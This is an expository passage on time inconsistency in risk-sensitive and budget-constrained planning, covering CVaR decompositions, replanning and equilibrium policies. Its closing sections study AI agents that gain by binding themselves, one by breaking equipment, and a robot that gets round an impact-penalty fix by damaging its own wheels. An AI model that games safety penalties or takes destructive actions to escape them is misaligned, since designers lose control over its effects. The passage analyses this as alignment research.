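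A coherent risk measure must be convex and scale with the cost, so that doubling every cost doubles the risk. In the entropic family, only the mean and the worst case meet both conditions. CVaR is coherent and depends only on the cost distribution, so the theorem implies that it can be time-consistent only at its two extremes, the mean and the worst case.

Chow and Pavone write that Shapiro proved a related result, that expectation and the worst case are the only time-consistent coherent measures. They omit the condition on distributions, and the statement is false without it. Nested CVaR is also coherent and time-consistent, and Chow and Pavone's own method uses measures of this kind.

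Beiglböck and colleagues also consider a weaker condition, which allows the risk to depend on both the distribution and the way information arrives. With an additional technical assumption about limits, the time-consistent measures are exactly the nested ones whose one-step assessment depends only on the conditional distribution of the next value. If the measure is coherent, each step takes the highest value among a set of weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. A designer who wants a coherent and time-consistent measure between the mean and the worst case therefore has to accept that the measured risk depends on when information arrives.

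Discounting complicates entropic measures because they don't scale in proportion to the cost. Multiplying a cost by γ and assessing it at risk aversion θ gives γ times the risk of the original cost at θγ. An agent that replans after t steps, discounting costs to that date, must therefore use θγ^t to stay consistent with its first plan. With γ = 0.9, the right value after ten steps is about 35% of the original. An agent that keeps using θ is more cautious than it planned to be, and may abandon its plan even without a budget. The mean, the worst case and nested CVaR do not have this problem.

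### Plans that tie at the start

Even a time-consistent objective doesn't guarantee that every optimal plan stays optimal. Suppose the road from A to B is closed, so the traveler has to go through B′. The lowest nested CVaR is then 125 minutes, achieved by detouring through B in busy traffic. The traveler's choice in normal traffic doesn't affect this number, so a plan to take the direct road in normal traffic, for a total of 70 minutes, is optimal at A. It stops being optimal at B′, because the detour takes 65.

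Osogami and Morimura define a separate property, optimality-consistency, to rule this out. If one cost is no riskier than another in every possible next state and strictly less risky in at least one, an optimality-consistent measure must rank it as strictly less risky now. Nested CVaR fails this test because improvements outside the worst outcomes may not change its value. The worst-case measure also fails. If one branch costs 4 whatever the agent does, reducing the cost of another branch from 2 to 1 doesn't change the maximum. The mean passes the test, as do entropic measures with a finite θ.

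One remedy is to combine the two at every step:

η · (mean) + (1 − η) · (CVaR), with η between 0 and 1.

Every outcome then has some weight, so the traveler strictly prefers 65 minutes to 70 in normal traffic. Another remedy is to plan backward from the end and choose the best action in every state, even states that don't affect the overall value. This plan is optimal at every date, although another planning method may return one of the tied plans.

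### Budgets on nested risk

If a nested measure appears in the constraint, the agent faces the same difficulty as with expected cost. Take the discounted version of Haviv's example and replace the mean with nested CVaR at 80%. Chain 1 has a probability of 0.5 and the highest cost, so it accounts for 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of the worst outcomes, and y accounts for the other 0.375. Measured from x, the risk is

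- 0.9 × (0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.05) = 0.129 with action a, and
- 0.9 × (0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.1) = 0.146 with action b.

With a budget equal to the first figure, the agent at x plans to take a. When it reaches y and solves again with that budget, b has a cost of only 0.1, so the agent switches to b.

The recursion that divides an expected budget among the next states carries over with one change. Chow and Pavone replace the average of the next budgets with their one-step risk. With discounting added, the condition becomes

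c(s, a) + γ · ρ( b′(s′) ) ≤ b.

In the example, the next budgets must satisfy 0.625 × b′(chain 1) + 0.375 × b′(y) ≤ 0.144. Chain 1 needs 0.2, which leaves 0.05 for y, as it did under the mean, and the agent takes a. Chow and Pavone's rule gives every next state its planned cost plus an equal share of the slack. This rule still works because adding the same amount to every next budget raises the one-step risk by exactly that amount.

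The inconsistency remains under an entropic risk limit. For θ > 0, requiring (1/θ) · log E[exp(θX)] to be at most d is the same as requiring E[exp(θX)] to be at most exp(θd). This limits the expected value of a transformed cost, so a low value on one branch can again offset a high value on another.

### Whether static CVaR can be planned step by step

Designers who find nested CVaR too cautious may prefer to keep static CVaR and look for another way to plan with it. For several years, many researchers believed an agent could do this by carrying forward a risk level instead of a budget.

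The idea starts from a correct formula by Pflug and Pichler. The papers on this question use rewards, so CVaR here is the average reward in the worst fraction α of outcomes, and higher is better. If the process enters state s with probability p(s), then

CVaR_α = min over ζ of Σ ζ(s) · ( CVaR in state s at level αζ(s)/p(s) ).

The number ζ(s) is the share of the worst outcomes that pass through s. These shares add up to 1, and no level may exceed 1. If the outcomes that pass through s are exactly the worst half of all outcomes, then ζ(s) = 1 and the level in s is 1, so the agent should consider the plain average there.

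In 2015 Chow, Tamar and others turned this formula into a planning method. Working backward, the agent finds the best action for every combination of state and risk level, and then minimizes over ζ. Chow and colleagues believed this gave the best policy for all starting risk levels at once, as long as the grid of risk levels was fine enough. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a one-step example.

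The process starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and α is 0.5. In s₂ the reward is 10. In s₁ the agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0, or a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. If it takes the safe action, the worst half of all outcomes are those in s₁, and the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the −50 outcomes and some of the 10s, and the CVaR is −14. Randomizing does not help, so the best achievable value is 0, but the recursion gives 4.

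The error comes from the order of the two choices, so a finer grid cannot remove it. In the real problem, the agent first fixes its policy, which determines the worst half of the outcomes. The recursion instead fixes the shares first and then picks the best action for the resulting risk level. If s₁ has a share of 1, the level there is 1, and gambling is best because its average reward is 40. At low levels, the safe action is best. The recursion can use whichever action is better at each level, but an agent in s₁ can take only one of them. The minimum is at a share of 0.6, where the two actions tie at 0 and the 10 in s₂ contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4.

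This result contradicts two theorems in the 2015 paper and the optimality claims of several later ones, including work by Stanko and Macek and by Ding and Feinberg. It also affects applications that relied on the method, such as motion planning for automated vehicles. The formula remains valid for evaluating a policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level. Hau and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed the problem because the method fails only when the agent optimizes.

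They find that a published decomposition of a related measure, the entropic value at risk, has a more serious error because it is wrong even for a fixed policy. Value at risk, the threshold that separates the worst outcomes from the rest, does allow step-by-step planning. Its decomposition maximizes over risk levels, so the agent can choose levels and actions in either order without changing the result.

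Two years later, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) examined why the method fails. It considers deterministic policies that choose actions based on the state and the current risk level. The recursion never underestimates the CVaR of such a policy, and it is exact only if the agent can assign risk levels to all histories without contradiction. In one example, the recursion leaves the risk level in a state at 0.5, where the policy takes action 2. But with that action, all of the worst outcomes pass through this state, so its level should be 1, where the policy would take action 1 instead.

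Godbout and Durand also prove that a better algorithm could not achieve the original goal. In the same example, starting risk levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 in that state, but the best actions there are 2, 3 and 1, respectively, so no single rule based on the state and the risk level can be optimal for all three. They therefore recommend training a separate policy for each target level.

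An older approach, which adds the accumulated reward or cost to the state, is unaffected. For costs, CVaR at 20% equals

min over z of { z + E[ max(X − z, 0) ] / 0.2 }.

Once the agent fixes z, it only has to minimize an ordinary expectation, the average amount by which the total exceeds z. Bellman's principle then applies, as long as the agent remembers the cost so far. But the accumulated total can take many more values than a risk level between 0 and 1, so researchers looked for an alternative.

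In the traveler example, z = 80 is optimal at A. If the traveler reaches B′ in busy traffic and keeps this value, the average excess is 0.2 × 80 = 16 minutes on the direct road and 45 on the detour, so the traveler takes the direct road as planned. If the traveler instead chooses z again at B′, he or she again compares a CVaR of 160 minutes on the direct road with 125 on the detour, and takes the detour.

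## Should the agent commit to its first plan, replan, or allow for its own later replanning?

An agent should keep to its first plan if the budget limits a total that someone will actually bear. Replanning with the full budget makes sense only if the designer wants the limit to reset at each date. An agent that is going to replan can often stay within its original budget by taking its later choices into account when it plans, but it may lose most of the reward.

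### Three responses

Strotz described all three responses for a consumer whose preferences shift over time. A consumer who doesn't notice this makes a new best plan at every date and becomes what Strotz calls a spendthrift. One who notices can precommit, either by making the later choice irrevocable or by arranging a penalty for changing course. If neither is possible, the consumer can look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", which Strotz calls consistent planning.

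Pollak (1968) called a consumer who overlooks the problem naive and one who plans around it sophisticated. Peleg and Yaari (1973) modeled consistent planning as a game. As Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) explain in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, each decision date is a separate player, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only its own choice.

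The same idea works for an agent that gets the full budget d at every date. A policy π is an equilibrium if two conditions hold in every state y, at every date:

- The expected discounted cost from y onward, C_y(π), is at most d.
- No other choice of action at y, followed by π from the next step on, meets this limit and earns more.

The agent controls only its current action and treats its later choices as part of the environment. If the problem has a last step and every state offers a zero-cost action, we can find an equilibrium by working backward. The cost from each next state is then at most the budget d, so taking a zero-cost action now gives a total discounted cost of at most γd, and at least one action always stays within the budget.

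### The three-state example again

Nothing follows s2, so the foresighted agent spends there with probability 1. In s1 it knows that spending in s2 will add 0.9 to its cost. That leaves 0.1 of the budget, so it spends in s1 with probability 0.1. The cost from s1 is again 1, so the agent also spends in s0 with probability 0.1.

| Response | Probability of spending in s0, s1, s2 | Reward | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
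| Commit to the first plan | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Replan with the full budget | 1, 1, 1 | 5.61 | 2.71 |
| Allow for later replanning | 0.1, 0.1, 1 | 1.29 | 1 |

An agent that allows for its own later replanning stays within the budget but loses more than half the reward, because 0.81 of the budget goes to s2, where spending earns the least. If it can't randomize, it saves in s0 and s1, spends in s2 and earns even less, 0.81.

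The foresighted agent would therefore gain by binding its later choices. Doing so would raise its reward from 1.29 to 3, so at s0 it would give up as much as 1.71 in reward for the ability to commit. Committing only to save in s2 would raise its reward to 2.1, because it would then spend for certain in s1, while committing only to save in s1 would raise it to just 1.38. A naive agent would give up no reward for either commitment, because it already expects to follow its plan.

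The agent can bind itself by doing anything that makes later spending impossible, including breaking the equipment it would spend on, so the designer may not like the method it chooses. The agent loses its incentive to bind itself if the designer stops renewing the budget.

### How foresight does elsewhere

The three responses rank differently in other examples. The table gives reward and cost for two earlier examples, the one-state process in which the best plan waits (with discount factors of 0.99 for reward and 0.9 for cost) and the discounted version of Haviv's example.

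| Example | Budget | Commit | Replan with the full budget | Allow for later replanning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | 1 | 80.3 at cost 1 | 0 at cost 0 | 10 at cost 1 |
| Haviv, discounted | 0.1125 | 4.5 at cost 0.1125 | 9 at cost 0.135 | 9 at cost 0.135 |

In the waiting example, the naive agent keeps postponing and never acts. The foresighted agent knows that it won't refrain from acting later just to keep to today's plan, so it acts with probability 0.1 at every step. It earns 10, which is far less than the committed agent earns but much more than the naive agent, which earns nothing.

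In Haviv's example, foresight doesn't help because the agent at x can predict that it will take action b at y, but has no decision at x that could compensate. Foresight can fail in the same way even if every later state has a plan within the limit. If s0 in the three-state example had an unavoidable cost of 0.5, the later choices would still cost 1 from s1, and the discounted total would be 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. A committed agent could keep the total within the limit of 1.

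The traveler example compares the three approaches without a budget. For a traveler who minimizes CVaR at 20%, committing to the best plan gives a CVaR of 96 minutes, and replanning at B′ gives 125. A traveler who foresees that going to B′ will lead to the detour through B drives A–B–C instead, for a CVaR of 120. Likewise, a rover that predicts it would turn back after a bad reading heads for tunnel B from the start.

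In problems with no last step, an equilibrium may not exist unless the agent can randomize. An example is the endless version of the three-state chain, where spending always costs 1 and always earns something. Without randomizing, the budget allows the agent to spend in a state only if it will never spend again. If it spent in some state and never afterward, then in the next state it would also expect no later spending, so it would spend there, which is a contradiction. If it never spent at all, the budget would allow it to spend right away, and it would. With randomizing, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the agent spends with probability 0.1 in every state.

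The other difficulty is that there may be several equilibria. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) describe an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. It can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 one step later, 3/4 after that, and so on. A naive agent always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. A foresighted agent would wait only if it expected to collect at the next step. It might collect 1/2 immediately, expecting to pass up the next chance, or wait and collect 2/3. Both are equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one the agent follows.

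### Work on computing equilibria

The closest work on budgets comes from mathematical finance. Christensen and Lindensjö (2019), in *Moment constrained optimal dividends*, consider a company that pays dividends out of a randomly changing surplus and limits the expected discounted number of payments. This limit is a discounted cost budget with a cost of 1 per payment. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously used the game approach for a control problem that a constraint makes time-inconsistent.

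Under a limit of 0.5, a company with a small surplus can plan to pay a dividend once the surplus has grown, because discounting makes a payment far enough in the future count for less than 0.5. When the time comes, the payment counts for 1, and a fresh limit of 0.5 forbids it. Christensen and Lindensjö solve the problem both with commitment and as a game. In both solutions, the company waits until the surplus reaches an upper level and then pays out enough to bring it down to a lower one. With commitment, these levels come from adding a cost to each payment, and that cost depends on the starting surplus.

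In *On the time consistent solution to optimal stopping problems with expectation constraint*, Christensen, Klein and Schultz (2023) study when to stop a random process, subject to a limit on the expected time until stopping. The best initial plan may stop early in some cases to save time for more promising ones. They doubt that an agent would follow this plan, because when the time comes to stop early, continuing looks better, and the agent can tell itself that it will stop early in some future run instead.

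Their equilibrium has to meet the time limit from every state. The three-state plan to spend only in s0 shows that this requirement alone wouldn't prevent respending. The policy must also give the agent no reason to deviate in any state, and under the three-state plan the agent has a reason to deviate in s1. Christensen and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, an equilibrium randomizes only where stopping and continuing are equally good or where the expected time exactly equals the limit. The foresighted agent in the three-state example fits this pattern, since it randomizes in s0 and s1, where its expected cost is exactly 1.

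Research on Markov decision processes has mostly studied causes of time inconsistency other than cost budgets, such as discounting at a changing rate. In *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, Cao and Wang (2026) allow rewards to depend on the date and state from which the agent evaluates them, but include no budget. They prove that a randomized equilibrium exists even with infinitely many states, under conditions on how fast rewards can grow. To do this, they add a bonus for randomness, find an equilibrium of the modified problem and then shrink the bonus to zero.

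Finding the equilibrium is harder than proving that it exists. Cao and Wang use a form of policy iteration, which converges quickly if the agent discounts the future strongly enough. They also give a two-state example with weak discounting that has only one equilibrium, yet the algorithm ends up alternating between two other policies. The endless chain suggests why. Spending now is the best response if the agent will never spend later. But if it will always spend later, its future cost is already over budget, so the lowest-cost response is to save. An algorithm that starts from either policy therefore alternates between the two and never reaches the equilibrium probability of 0.1.

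Cao and Wang also point out that existing reinforcement learning algorithms for such discounting mostly compute the policy that is best as judged at the start, which is right only for an agent that will stick to it. Work on learning equilibria is recent. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) studies policy iteration in continuous time, and *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning equilibria in continuous time as very limited.

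### Two agents in the same state

Osogami and Morimura present the case against commitment as a puzzle. One agent makes an optimal plan, takes its first action and arrives in a new state. A second agent starts in that state and makes its own optimal plan. The state contains everything relevant to predicting what happens next, so the two agents seem indistinguishable, yet they may act differently if the first sticks to its plan.

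A state that leaves out what the first agent has already spent would explain the three-state example, where one agent arrives in s1 with nothing left and the other starts there with a budget of 1. But time inconsistency remains in Osogami and Morimura's formal model, which includes the whole history and the accumulated reward in the state. In their traveler example, the first traveler has already driven for 10 minutes, which adds the same constant to every plan and leaves the variance unchanged.

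Two agents in the same state can face different problems, contrary to the puzzle's assumption. The state determines the probabilities of future events, but not the limit someone has set or which other outcomes that limit has to cover. Two branch offices with identical prospects can have different allowances if one shares a budget with a third office that is losing money. In the discounted version of Haviv's example, the agent that comes from x has a remaining budget of 0.05 at y, while one that starts at y has 0.1125. The puzzle disappears if we count the remaining budget as part of the state, because the two agents are then in different states.

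Osogami and Morimura conclude that designers should choose objectives and constraints for which the two travelers agree. They don't recommend that the first traveler imitate the second.

### When each response is right

The first plan earns the most of any policy that meets the budget as measured at the start. It already accounts for everything the agent expected it might learn. The rover's plan, for instance, could have specified a different tunnel for each sensor reading. An observation the model allowed for is therefore no reason to abandon the plan.

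An agent has good reason to replan when it observes something its model did not allow for. Strotz argues that people don't bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they will also give something up to keep their options open. An agent with a faulty model is in a similar position. It can often do better by committing to the budget rather than the plan, and replanning within whatever budget remains.

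The best argument for a fresh budget is Shapiro's requirement that decisions ignore scenarios that can no longer happen, which suits a limit meant to protect the people affected at each date. But even a designer who wants to allow a cost of 1 from each date onward in the three-state example shouldn't use naive replanning, because the agent's actual cost is then 2.71 from s0 and 1.9 from s1. If the agent allows for its own later replanning, its cost from every state is exactly 1.

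Allowing for later replanning is otherwise a second-best choice. *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences* (2025) recommends it for a shareholder who knows about the inconsistency but lacks the self-control or the means to commit. Software usually has the means, because it can store a policy and run it unchanged. Allowing for replanning is more useful when different parties make the later decisions, for example when each session of a long task starts with a new planner and a new budget that the first planner can't alter.

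For a person, it may be unclear which date's preferences should count. Strotz compares the individual over time to "an infinity of individuals", and Gul and Pesendorfer note that judgments about welfare often become ambiguous. Someone who locks away savings puts today's preferences ahead of next year's. The question is easier for an artificial agent whose designer sets the budget, because the designer can say whether the limit covers the whole run or starts again at each date.

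### Agents that restrict themselves to avoid a penalty

AI alignment researchers have found a similar incentive in impact penalties, which reduce an agent's reward when it causes large changes to its surroundings. Unlike budgets, these penalties have no cap on their total. Each compares the agent's situation with a baseline, such as the initial state or what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

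*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, a 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give something up to restrict its own later choices. The post's example is a robot on a grid that earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty depends on how easily the robot could reach a red button, which it has no reason to visit. If reaching the red button counts as 1, being n steps away counts as γ^n, and the penalty is the change in this number.

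The short route to the blue button takes 8 steps but passes within 3 squares of the red button. The long route takes 46 steps and stays at least 7 squares away from it. Suppose the robot can block itself from moving south, toward the red button, for a number of turns. It incurs one penalty for losing that ability, then takes the short route without further penalties. This gives a better result than either route without the block.

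The three-state agent would accept a loss to rule out spending that it would otherwise do, but the robot does so to rule out a move it would never make. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model of consistent planning, removing an option that a person wouldn't choose makes no difference, so anyone who strictly prefers to have an option removed must expect that they would otherwise choose it. The robot is an exception because its penalty depends on what it could do as well as on what it does.

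A penalty that depended only on the states the robot visits and the actions it takes would be an ordinary part of the reward, so Bellman's principle would apply and the robot would gain nothing by restricting itself. One possible fix is to calculate the penalty as if the robot still had all its original actions. But the robot could get around this by damaging its own wheels, which changes the state of the world but not its list of actions.
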